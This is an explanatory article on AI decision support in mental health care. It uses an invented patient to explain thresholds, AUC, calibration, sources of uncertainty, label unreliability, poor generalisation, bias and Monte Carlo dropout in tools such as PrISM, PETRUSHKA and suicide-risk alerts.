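# AI decision support in mental health care: uncertain predictions and clinical judgement

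## What decision support in mental health does and who decides

Decision support in mental health care is software that gives a clinician a prediction, ranking or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. The prediction may concern the patient's diagnosis, the treatment most likely to help, or the risk of a suicide attempt or a crisis. Clinicians make these judgements mostly from conversation, questionnaires and case history, because psychiatry has few biological tests. Finding a treatment that works often takes several attempts. *Blocking the Reflection* (Verhees, Wiest and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in psychiatry, reports that no more than 28% of patients with major depression reach remission on a first-line treatment. Developers hope that software trained on data from many past patients can shorten the search, but according to the same review, most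 psychiatric models are still research projects that have not been validated or have been validated only on old records.

Kellogg and Sadeh-Sharvit (2022), in *Pragmatic AI-augmentation in mental healthcare*, distinguish decision support from automation, which takes over repetitive work such as administering questionnaires, and from chatbots that coach or treat patients directly. Some decision support tools do collect their data through a chatbot, but a clinician then reads the result and assesses the patient.

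### Three uses, one patient

Anna, an invented patient, is 29 and has felt low for most of a year. She sleeps badly, has stopped seeing friends and dreads speaking at work. Depression may have made her withdraw, long-standing social anxiety may have isolated her until her mood sank, or she may have both conditions.

Anna applies to an online clinic that offers separate treatment programmes for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, 2025) describes PrISM, a model built for such a clinic in Southern Denmark. It uses Anna's answers to items from six questionnaires and eight facts about her background. The model combines the answers into a score for each questionnaire and converts the scores into four probabilities, one per treatment. For Anna, these might be 55% for depression, 38% for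 social phobia, 5% for panic disorder and 2% for specific phobia. A psychologist on the screening team then decides whether to invite her to an interview and what to explore there.

PrISM's developers used the records of 1,068 adults and treated the clinic psychologists' choice of treatment as the correct answer for each. The model therefore predicts which treatment experienced staff would choose. The records don't show whether that choice was the best one for the patient.

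In England, some services in NHS Talking Therapies, the public programme for common mental health problems, use a tool named Limbic Access at the same stage. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by staff of the tool's maker, describes how it works. A chatbot collects the patient's details and symptoms, and the clinician receives a report with the likely primary and secondary problems, a risk level and the questionnaire scores. If the likely problem remains unclear, the software adds further questionnaires. Anna would probably get one on social anxiety. A clinician then assesses the patient with the report in hand.

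Suppose Anna and her doctor later agree to try an antidepressant. Several drugs would be reasonable, and a tool can rank them. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, PETRUSHKA. Anna enters her age, symptoms and treatment history, and says which side effects she most wants to avoid. Her doctor enters her other illnesses and medicines and can exclude drugs that would be unsafe for her. The software first predicts how severe her symptoms would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, using the English primary care records of 187,757 people who took it. It then adds the expected difference between fluoxetine and each alternative, which the developers estimated from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants. Similar two-step calculations estimate her chances of stopping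 each drug early and of having particular side effects.

PETRUSHKA combines all this into one ranking, giving equal weight to symptom relief, the chance of staying on the drug and side effects. Anna's preferences determine how the weight for side effects is divided among nausea, weight gain, insomnia and others. She and her doctor see the top three drugs, with dots for the strength of each recommendation and numbers for the side effects, and choose together. The developers made a value judgement in giving the three factors equal weight. A patient desperate for relief might want it to count for more, but she can say so only in the conversation with her doctor.

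The last use is to identify patients who may be in danger. Anna also has headaches and visits a neurology clinic, where nobody routinely asks about suicide. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested a model in clinics like this one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When a patient checks in, the model calculates the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days from diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic data already in the record. If the probability is 2% or more, the clinician sees an alert and decides whether to assess the patient's suicide risk in person. The alert doesn't specify a treatment. Alerts appeared for 8% of visits.

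Related tools estimate the risk of a mental health crisis among people already known to specialist services. *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)* (Patel, Oram and colleagues, 2022) describes one used in the NHS. It defines a crisis as admission to a psychiatric hospital, or acceptance by a community crisis service, within 28 days. The tool's inputs include age, accommodation and employment, and staff can use the result to decide whom to review first.

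The harm from an error differs in each case. The clinician can correct a poor guess about Anna's diagnosis during the interview. A poor choice of drug may mean weeks of illness and unpleasant side effects before anyone can tell it was the wrong one. A needless suicide alert takes up a few minutes and perhaps causes some distress, but if the system misses someone in danger, it could mean that nobody asks them about suicide.

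### How to read the numbers

All three uses rely on probabilities, and a probability alone does not determine what to do. A decision threshold is the value at which the software or the clinic acts. With a threshold of 2%, a patient at 2.1% triggers an alert and a patient at 1.9% does not, although their probabilities hardly differ.

Three measures describe how a tool performs at a given threshold. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 will have a crisis in the next month. Sensitivity is the share of those 20 that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of the other 980 that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have a crisis. The table shows results for the same invented tool at two thresholds.

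| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Crises flagged, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 98 | 196 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 12 of 110, or 11% | 16 of 212, or 8% |

Lowering the threshold finds four more people and adds 98 false alarms. Statistics cannot determine whether that is a good trade. The cohort study *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* bases the choice on the relative importance of misses and false alarms. It also links the extra work for clinicians to the threshold, the handling of repeat alerts and how many of the flagged risks they already knew about. Walsh and colleagues likewise report a threshold of 2% for clinics without routine suicide screening and 3% for settings where staff screen everyone.

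Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were heading for a crisis, and sensitivity stayed at 60% and specificity at 90%, the tool would flag 120 of them along with 80 others. Its positive predictive value would rise from 11% to 60%. A figure from a hospital ward is therefore a poor guide to how the same tool will perform in a general practice, where crises are less common.

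Another measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well a model ranks patients by risk, without using a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will have the outcome than to one who will not. A model with an AUC of 0.80 ranks 80% of such pairs correctly, and one with an AUC of 0.50 does no better than chance. In *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022) report an AUC of 0.797 for predicting crises within 28 days, with a sensitivity of 58%. Verhees and colleagues cite a model that predicts response to ten antidepressants with an AUC of 0.65, while PrISM had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 for its four treatments.

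PrISM's task was easier, since the psychologists whose choices it predicts presumably saw the same questionnaires. Even so, its balanced accuracy (the share of patients it classified correctly, averaged over the four treatments) was 0.79, so a model with an excellent AUC can still have a wrong top prediction for about one patient in five.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 70% probability of depression and about 70 prove to have it, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 do, it is overconfident. AUC does not detect this fault because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every probability were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but an alert set at 2% would miss everyone whose real risk is between 2% and 4%.

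The Vanderbilt trial is a reason to check a tool's calibration wherever it is used. The 561 patients above the threshold had an average predicted risk of 3.3% to 3.4%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days. Walsh and colleagues found none in the hospital's records. The records may have missed some attempts, and the alerts may have prevented others, but the predicted risks may also have been too high for neurology patients.

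### Why 55% can mean different things

The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, so its confidence that Anna has depression is 55%. That number can be low or unreliable for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

Data uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty) remains when the available information is not enough to determine the answer. Anna's questionnaires show that she is sad and afraid of meetings, which fits both conditions. Kelly created a similar fictional patient for his interviews with the Danish psychologists, and the clinical notes describe that case as ambivalent, with a tendency to treat depression first. So a clinician can sometimes act sensibly while the diagnosis is still uncertain.

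Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) is uncertainty about which model fits, and more or better data could reduce it. If few of the 1,068 people in the Danish records resembled Anna, the model has little relevant data for her case, whatever probability it outputs.

Model ambiguity occurs when several models that perform about equally well give different answers for the same patient. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared 880 language-model raters that judged the same interviews for signs of depression. Among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two drawn at random disagreed on 40% of their verdicts. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters that met stricter standards. One participant's questionnaire score was well below the usual cut-off for depression, yet half of all 880 raters screened that person positive. A clinic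 normally buys one tool, so its staff never see what an equally good competitor would have answered.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting or rejecting its advice. In their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on this distinction because a questionnaire about trust does not measure whether people follow the right advice. A psychologist may think highly of a tool and still overrule it in Anna's case, while another may distrust it but follow its advice because forty referrals are waiting.

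Overtrust means relying on advice more than its quality warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less. Although both terms refer to trust, researchers detect them through behaviour. A clinician shows overtrust by following wrong advice and undertrust by rejecting correct advice. Suppose Anna's main problem is social anxiety. If the tool ranks depression first and the psychologist accepts this, the psychologist has overtrusted it. If the tool ranks social anxiety first and the psychologist dismisses this, the psychologist has undertrusted it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires some way to tell the two apart.

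Counting every agreement with wrong advice as overtrust would include a psychologist who had already settled on depression before the tool wrongly said the same, although the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter method that counts only cases in which either the person's first judgement or the advice is correct, but not both. It measures how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their judgement despite wrong advice. This requires the experimenter to record a judgement before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. The same number recruited novices for the task, so their results should be applied to clinicians with caution.

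### Who decides

In each of the three uses a clinician makes the final decision, sometimes jointly with Anna in her case. But designers make decisions too. Whoever set the threshold at 2% decided that a neurologist would get no prompt about a patient at 1.9%, and so would have no alert to accept or overrule.

Systems also differ in how they divide cases between the model and the clinician. PrISM gives its four probabilities for every patient, and a psychologist looks at all of them. In another design, called referral, the model handles cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a clinician. Kellogg and Sadeh-Sharvit give an example from radiology, where doctors could leave the preliminary reading of images to software and concentrate on cases that are complicated or that the algorithm finds ambiguous. When the model advises on every case, the clinician is exposed to all its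 errors but has a chance to catch them. Referral saves time, but errors made with high confidence may go unreviewed.

Referring a case to a clinician also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Suppose a model would be right on 80 of 100 patients. It answers the 70 cases where its confidence is highest and gets 63 right. It refers the other 30, of which it would have got 17 right. Referral improves accuracy only if clinicians get at least 18 of those 30 right, and these cases are likely to be hard for people too. Clinicians often disagree with each other. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians sorted written psychiatric cases into four levels of urgency, and pairs who rated the same case agreed 63.1% of the time on average.

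Giving clinicians good advice may not be enough. Verhees and colleagues cite a study of diagnostic case descriptions in which physicians with access to a system's recommendations got 76% of cases right, while the system alone got 92%. The physicians had mostly kept to their own first ideas. If the system had been less accurate than they were, the same habit would have protected their patients. The central question is therefore how to divide the work between clinician and system to get the best decision for the patient when a prediction is uncertain and the clinician may also be wrong.

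## Why predictions in mental health are uncertain

How clinicians and AI should divide the work depends partly on where the uncertainty comes from. Anna's questionnaire answers fit both depression and social anxiety. Records from another 100,000 patients would not show which she has, but asking her one more question might. More records would help if the model's estimate for her were unreliable because its developers had data on too few patients like her. "More data" can mean more patients, more information about each patient, more accurate diagnoses and outcomes, or patients from other clinics, and each of these reduces a different part of the uncertainty.

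### Diagnoses on which clinicians disagree

Developers train a diagnostic model on data from patients whom clinicians have already diagnosed, and they treat those diagnoses, called labels, as correct. In psychiatry, a diagnosis usually comes from an interview, and a second clinician who interviewed the same patient might have chosen a different one.

The field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, measured how well clinicians agreed when they diagnosed the same patient. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), patients at eleven academic centres had two interviews on separate occasions, each with a different clinician who did not know of any previous diagnosis. The clinicians interviewed as they normally would, and the trials accepted patients with several conditions or unclear symptoms.

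The researchers reported agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30. If they chose those 30 at random, both would diagnose it in about 9 patients and both would rule it out in about 49, so they would agree on 58. If they instead both diagnose it in 15 and both rule it out in 55, they agree on 70, and kappa is (70 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.29. Although they agree on 70% of patients overall, the second clinician diagnosed depression in only half of the 30 patients the first one did.

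The field trials found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression in adults, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. Generalised anxiety disorder had a kappa of 0.20 at the one site with results. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had a much higher kappa, 0.67, across two sites for military veterans. So a model of PTSD has more reliable labels to learn from than a model of depression.

Overlapping conditions may explain some of the disagreement. At the Houston site, only a minority of patients had just one of four common diagnoses. If one clinician lists PTSD, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they agree only on PTSD. Some patients' symptoms may also have changed between interviews. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, pointed out in Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety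 can fluctuate over several weeks.

A more structured interview seems to improve agreement. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (2020), 60 people went through the same computer-assisted interview twice, and kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder. The study was small and its participants were not the field trial patients, so the interview may not account for the whole difference. Agreement also doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, just as two doctors' agreement that a patient has a fever doesn't establish which disease caused it.

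Disagreement between clinicians limits how accurate a model can appear. Suppose two clinicians are each right about 82 of 100 patients and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right about 67 patients and both wrong about 3, so they will agree on about 70%, as in the example above. A model that never made a mistake would score only 82% if researchers graded it against either clinician. To score higher, it would have to reproduce some of that clinician's mistakes. PrISM's high AUCs measure agreement with the Danish psychologists, so they may partly reflect the psychologists' habits.

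For Anna, this disagreement is data uncertainty. If half of all psychologists would diagnose her with depression after reading her questionnaires, a good model of their diagnoses should give her a probability of about 50%. Training the model on more patients would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't move it closer to 0% or 100%. Better labels, from structured interviews or from two clinicians who discuss each case, could reduce this uncertainty.

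Labels for treatment response can also be wrong, because health records often don't state plainly whether a drug worked. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) describes an antidepressant decision aid whose developers counted a response whenever a patient took a drug for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another antidepressant. Anna would count as a responder if she kept renewing a prescription that did nothing for her. In *Phenotyping antidepressant treatment response with deep learning in electronic health records* (2026), researchers used clinical notes instead. Reviewers sorted 3,996 sets of notes into "improved" and "no evidence of improvement", and the researchers trained language models to do the same. One of these models had a positive predictive value of 0.80, so the reviewers had seen no evidence of improvement in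 about one in five of the cases it labelled as improved. Developers can partly compensate for random label errors by including more patients, but this doesn't remove the bias if the errors mostly run in one direction.

### What the inputs leave out

Suppose Anna tells the psychologist that she was afraid of speaking up at school, years before her mood sank. That would make it more likely that social anxiety was the original problem. The model's four probabilities cannot reflect this early fear unless one of PrISM's questionnaires covers it. Two patients who give identical answers get identical probabilities, even if their histories are very different.

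Clinicians also miss things in a first meeting. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the trials, notes that the clinicians had to diagnose patients from one interview, with very little information from other sources, and warns that this may not be enough to diagnose depression reliably. But a clinician who is unsure can see the patient again or call a relative, whereas a model uses only the inputs its developers chose.

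Missing context is also a form of data uncertainty, and most of it can remain even with a very large dataset. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from cardiology. A model used eight predictors, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. Although the dataset covered 40,830 people, the model explained only about 21% of the variation in outcomes. The rest, which statisticians often call irreducible, is irreducible only for a model with those eight predictors. Another measurement, or in Anna's case another question, might reduce it.

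### Models that fail in new places

PrISM's developers used records from a single online clinic. If an English service adopted the model, it would be assuming that patients in England who give the same answers should get the same treatment. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of assumption on five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia with 1,513 patients. The trials were unusually easy to compare because all five measured symptoms on the same scale after four weeks.

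For each trial, the researchers built a model that predicted which patients would be in remission at four weeks. They had 217 predictors, including psychiatric history, symptom scores and blood tests. They then tested the models in increasingly demanding ways. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests with results better than chance |
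|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 shows overfitting. With many predictors and few patients, some patterns in the training data are coincidences that do not recur in other people. Overfitting is a form of model uncertainty, and training on more patients reduces it. The figure fell further, to 0.54, when the researchers applied the models to other trials, and pooling four trials did not prevent this.

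Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the most useful information, or that outcomes may depend on local circumstances. Everyone in a trial, for example, goes through the same recruitment procedure and treatment protocol, so a model built on that trial alone cannot show how much either affects outcomes, however many patients take part. This is also model uncertainty, but to reduce it developers need data from many places, above all the place where clinicians will use the model.

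Researchers disagree about which extra information would improve predictions. The trials had no data on patients' social circumstances, which earlier research had linked to treatment outcomes in first-episode psychosis. Chekroud and colleagues see little evidence so far that brain scans or genetic tests would help, and they add that such tests would be hard to introduce in routine care. Geraci (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Major Depression*, is more hopeful. He reports that in depression data, genetic information explained one group of patients and clinical questionnaires another, so combining data types explained more patients than any single type did. However, he gives no accuracy figures, and he founded Netramark, a company with a commercial interest in this work.

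Some models do work on new groups of patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) trained models to predict remission after three months, using separate data from 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis, and tested each group's models on the other group. Balanced accuracy was between 63.5% and 65.7%, about the same as within each group and better than the 0.54 in the five trials. Models with only eight or nine variables did about as well. Still, a balanced accuracy of 65% means that, averaged over patients who reach remission and patients who do not, the model is wrong about a third of the time.

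*Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 308 models from studies that appeared up to September 2020. Developers or other researchers had tested only 20% of them on an independent group of patients. Among the 49 models for which the reviewers could compare AUCs, 38 did worse on the new patients. Only 22% of the 308 had any test of calibration, so for most of them nobody knew whether about 70% of patients given a 70% risk went on to have the predicted outcome.

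Meehan and colleagues also judged 94.5% of the models to be at high risk of bias, which means that faults in the design or analysis may have made the reported accuracy too high. The most common fault was too few outcomes for the number of predictors. For example, a dataset with 40 relapses and 10 candidate predictors has four events per predictor, which was about the median in the review. A common rule of thumb is at least ten. The shortage is worse for rare outcomes such as suicide attempts. The reviewers acknowledge that their rating tool may be too harsh, because a single serious fault is enough for a high-risk rating and some of its criteria suit older statistical methods better than machine learning. A high-risk rating means that a model's published accuracy is weak evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

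*Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (2024), a later review, found much the same situation. It considered only models that researchers had tested on independent patients, which should be the better ones. Most of the 28 studies it found on mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders were at high risk of bias, and only two raised little concern about both bias and relevance to ordinary practice. Both used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and information that clinics can readily obtain.

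### Equally accurate models with different answers

A model's predictions are uncertain even at the clinic where its developers collected their data, because they could have built many other models that are just as accurate but disagree with it about some patients. This is called model ambiguity. Suppose two models each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly. They may both be right about 65 patients and both wrong about 5, while each is right about 15 patients whom the other gets wrong. If the models choose between two diagnoses, they disagree about 30 patients, and Anna could easily be one of them.

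Riley and colleagues measured how large this effect can be with the heart attack data. They drew people at random from the dataset, returning each one before the next draw, until they had a new dataset of the original size. Some people appeared in it several times and others not at all. They built a new model from it in the same way as before, and repeated the process hundreds of times. This method, called bootstrapping, imitates recruiting different groups of patients from the same population.

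With all 40,830 people, the new models gave largely similar estimates. Someone with a risk of 20% in the original model had a risk between 15% and 25% in the others. The researchers then started again with only 500 people, 35 of whom had died. This time, someone with a risk of 20% in the original model could have a risk from about 0 to 80% in the others. Yet nearly all of these models had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.82. AUC averages over every pair of patients, so individual estimates can change a lot while the average stays almost the same.

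A developer who reported only the AUC would therefore miss this instability, which can also change decisions. If doctors acted at a risk of 10%, some people whose original estimate was 20% would have a 15% to 20% chance of falling below that threshold in another model. Riley and Collins (2023) add in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* that such instability eventually appears as poor calibration in new patients.

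An unstable model can still be useful. If doctors act at a risk of 5% and every plausible model puts a patient's risk between 30% and 100%, the decision is the same. Riley and colleagues also accept that a model may improve outcomes across a population while its estimates for individuals remain unstable. That may satisfy a health service that wants to reduce the total number of crises, but it would reassure Anna less.

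A small sample creates ambiguity called model uncertainty, which more patients reduce. How many patients are enough depends on the number of predictors and how common the outcome is, so where PrISM's 1,068 patients fall between 500 and 40,830 doesn't by itself show whether the sample is large enough. Developers' choices, such as which method to use and how to handle missing answers, add further ambiguity. Two models with different inputs may also disagree, however many patients their developers have data on. One might use Anna's sleep and mood while the other uses her avoidance of people, and both could be right on average about patients like her.

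### The drug the patient did not take

Choosing a treatment raises a difficulty that diagnosis does not. Anna's doctor wants to know how she would do on each of several drugs. If she takes sertraline for eight weeks, her record will show how she did on it, but it cannot show how she would have done on mirtazapine in the same eight weeks. Researchers call the missing result a counterfactual, and every patient in a training dataset lacks one for each drug they did not take.

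A model can therefore predict recovery fairly well and still be no help in choosing a drug. Suppose that, of 100 patients with depression, half have a recent, mild illness and half have a long, severe one. On any drug, 60% of the mild group and 30% of the severe group respond. A model that only separates mild from severe cases has an AUC of 0.65, counting tied pairs as half. A doctor can use it to judge a patient's prospects, and perhaps to decide to see the severe group again sooner, but not to choose between drugs, because in this example every drug works equally well for any given patient.

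The model for ten antidepressants that Verhees and colleagues cite has the same AUC, across 9,042 patients. They call this promising and note that the model is not yet in clinical use. This AUC does not show how much of the model's success comes from differences between drugs and how much from differences between patients. *Development of a differential treatment selection model for depression* (2024) reports a slightly higher AUC, 0.70 for remission, for a model built from clinical trials of six drugs with 5,032 participants. The same caution applies, because this AUC also measures how well the model predicts who recovers, not who would have recovered on a different drug.

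Doctors' choices make records harder to interpret. If they reserve a drug for patients whom other drugs have not helped, the records will show poor results for it, even if it was the best option for those patients. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning drugs by chance, so researchers can compare the groups fairly. PETRUSHKA takes the differences between drugs from such trials. But trial participants also take only one of the drugs at a time, so a trial measures an average difference between groups. Larger trials can narrow that average to people who resemble Anna in age, symptoms and history, which reduces model uncertainty. How far Anna differs from the average for such people remains data uncertainty.

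Trial participants may also differ from ordinary patients. *Precision Mental Health* (2025) predicts a range for how much better or worse each patient in a set of health records would do on duloxetine than on vortioxetine. These patients resembled the trial participants in age, sex and severity of depression, but many more of them had other illnesses and took other medicines. The trials and the records also used different depression scales. To combine them, the paper reduces each patient's initial score to whether the depression was at least moderate, which loses finer differences in severity.

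Geraci describes a Canadian research programme on the antidepressant escitalopram whose models did not have to make a prediction for every patient. For most patients, the models could not predict whether the drug would work, but he reports that the evidence for a small group was strong and held up when researchers repeated the analysis.

### Patients for whom the average is misleading

A single accuracy figure can hide poor results for a minority of patients. If a model is right about 75% of 900 patients from one group and 55% of 100 from another, its overall accuracy is 73%. A clinic that sees only the overall figure cannot tell that the model does little better than a coin toss for the smaller group.

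A team led by Farrokh Alemi at George Mason University found that models without information on race tended to recommend antidepressants that were less effective for African American patients, according to Technology Networks' *One-Size-Fits-All AI Mental Health Treatment Found To Show Racial Bias* (2026), which republishes material about the study. Models built specifically for these patients did better for every antidepressant in the study. The article gives no effect sizes, so the harm to patients could be large or small.

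The team stresses that race is not a biological cause of depression or of treatment response. It points instead to conditions that may be more common among African American patients, such as poverty, discrimination and poor access to mental health care. If so, race is a proxy for circumstances missing from the model's inputs, and information about those circumstances might serve patients better. In labelling outcomes, the researchers treated stopping a drug as a sign that it had failed, but people also stop because they cannot afford the next prescription or lose contact with their doctor. If that happens more often in one group, some of the difference may reflect access to care rather than the effect of the drugs.

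Risk estimates have more model uncertainty for people whose combination of characteristics was rare in the training data, as Riley, Collins and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025). Recruiting more patients in the existing proportions improves predictions for the majority first. To improve predictions for a minority, developers have to recruit more people from that group, and enough of them to report its accuracy and calibration separately.

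## How a model estimates its own uncertainty

Recruiting more patients takes years, but a psychologist has to decide about Anna this week. Developers have several methods for estimating how far off the model's prediction for her could be, which can help with that decision. PrISM, the model that gave Anna a 55% probability of depression, uses a method called Monte Carlo dropout. PrISM's design is simple enough to follow from the questionnaires to the result.

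### From questionnaire answers to four probabilities

*An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* (Kelly, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) lists 91 inputs. Most are answers to individual questions from standard questionnaires on depression, general anxiety, social anxiety, panic and phobias, and to three questions on quality of life. The others cover education, source of income, alcohol, drugs, current medication, earlier diagnoses and the treatment the patient applied for.

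PrISM first multiplies each answer by a weight and adds up the results for each questionnaire. The score is much like the totals psychologists already use, except that those count every question equally. Training sets the weights to reproduce past treatment choices as closely as possible, while pushing the weights of redundant questions towards zero. On the seven-question anxiety questionnaire, nearly all the weight went to two questions, one about trouble relaxing and one about uncontrollable worry.

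PrISM then weights these scores and the background facts again and adds them up separately for each treatment. For Anna, the four sums might be 2.00 for depression, 1.63 for social phobia, −0.40 for panic disorder and −1.31 for specific phobia. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

probability of a treatment = e^(its sum) / (total of e^(sum) over all four treatments)

For depression this is 7.39 / 13.43, or 55%. The other three come to 38%, 5% and 2%.

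Of the 1,068 patients in the records (the paper's abstract says 1,088), the developers used 801 to find the weights and kept 267 for testing. The psychologists, whose choices served as the true answers, had seen the same questionnaires, but they had also read what patients wrote in their own words, interviewed them and discussed unclear cases at a conference. PrISM therefore has to predict a decision that drew on more information than it has. This table shows how the 267 test patients came out:

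| Psychologists' choice | PrISM: depression | PrISM: panic disorder | PrISM: social phobia | PrISM: specific phobia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 72 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Panic disorder | 10 | 69 | 8 | 3 |
| Social phobia | 13 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| Specific phobia | 0 | 2 | 1 | 21 |

PrISM's top prediction matched the psychologists' choice for 207 patients, or 78%, and balanced accuracy was 0.79. PrISM most often confused Anna's two possible conditions, which accounted for 22 of the 60 mismatches. Of the 95 patients for whom PrISM put depression first, the psychologists treated 72 for depression, 13 for social phobia and 10 for panic disorder.

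Like the AUCs, these figures measure only agreement with the psychologists. Kelly and colleagues expect the model to be useful in screening, but they report neither its calibration nor a test at another clinic. They warn that it may perform differently elsewhere and suggest that other services retrain it on data from their own patients, which would take few resources.

### High probabilities for wrong answers

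PrISM's four probabilities total 100% for every patient, including those who need none of the four treatments. For example, one of the probabilities might be high for someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

A model can also give a high probability when its developers had no data on similar people. Suppose a man having chemotherapy sleeps badly, eats little and feels exhausted. Depression questionnaires cover all three symptoms, so his depression score is high. If the training data included nobody like him, the weights come from people whose exhaustion usually went with depression. The model may still give him a 95% probability of depression, because the formula only adds up weighted answers and ignores how many similar patients were in the records. More extreme answers tend to push the top probability closer to 100%, so the model's confidence can be highest for the kinds of patients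 its developers had the least data on.

Developers can correct probabilities that are too high on average, which is called recalibration. In one common method, temperature scaling, they divide the model's final sums by a fixed number before converting them into probabilities. They choose the number that gives the best fit in a separate group of patients. If there are only two possible diagnoses, dividing by 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and 60% becomes 55%.

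Suppose a model gave 100 patients a 90% probability of depression and 75 of them had it. Correcting the probability to 75% makes it accurate for the group as a whole. But suppose also that 90 of the patients resembled people in the training data and 72 of those had depression, while the other 10 were unusual and only 3 had it. The corrected probability is then close to the 80% rate among the ordinary patients but far above the 30% rate among the unusual ones.

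*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* points out that temperature scaling makes the same correction for everyone and gives no warning about an individual case. Scaling also doesn't change which cases look most uncertain when there are two possible answers. The man on chemotherapy would get a lower probability, but he would still look like one of the clearest cases of depression. To pick him out, the software needs information about his case that a single probability does not contain.

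### Monte Carlo dropout

In Monte Carlo dropout, the software repeats the same prediction many times, randomly leaving out parts of the model each time. In PrISM, each weight has a 5% chance of being set to zero on each run. One run might leave out Anna's answer about sleep, and the next might leave out an earlier diagnosis. Kelly reports that PrISM does 100 runs for each patient. The average of the 100 results is its confidence, and their spread is its estimate of model uncertainty.

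Two patients can both have an average result of 55% for depression, with one patient's results ranging from 50% to 60% and the other's from 25% to 85%. The second patient's result depends heavily on which parts of the model happen to be missing. Kelly and colleagues describe a real patient with signs of both moderately severe depression and panic disorder. PrISM ranked panic disorder first, as the psychologists had, but its results for the two disorders overlapped. PrISM displays each treatment's results as a shape, so a psychologist could see that both were plausible.

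The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which developers usually set by rule of thumb. If PrISM's developers had chosen 10% instead of 5%, the results would generally have spread more widely for every patient. A spread of 20 percentage points therefore has no fixed meaning until someone checks whether predictions with a wide spread are wrong more often. Kelly and colleagues illustrate the spread with individual patients but don't report such a check.

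Dropout can also fail to flag an unusual patient. The man on chemotherapy has several high answers that all raise his probability of depression. Leaving out one weight in twenty will often make little difference, so most of the 100 runs could still give him a probability above 90%. The software would then show high confidence and a narrow spread, because none of the runs compares him with the people in the training data.

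### Ensembles and the variance formula

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. The models may start from different random weights, train on different samples of patients or have different structures. Riley and colleagues' bootstrapped heart attack models were an ensemble.

PrISM's developers also trained their model 30 times to see whether the most important inputs stayed the same. The depression questionnaire had the most influence on the predicted probability of depression in 21 runs, and an earlier diagnosis of depression had the most in the other 9. For a patient who was depressed years ago but has a low questionnaire score today, these versions of the model might produce noticeably different probabilities.

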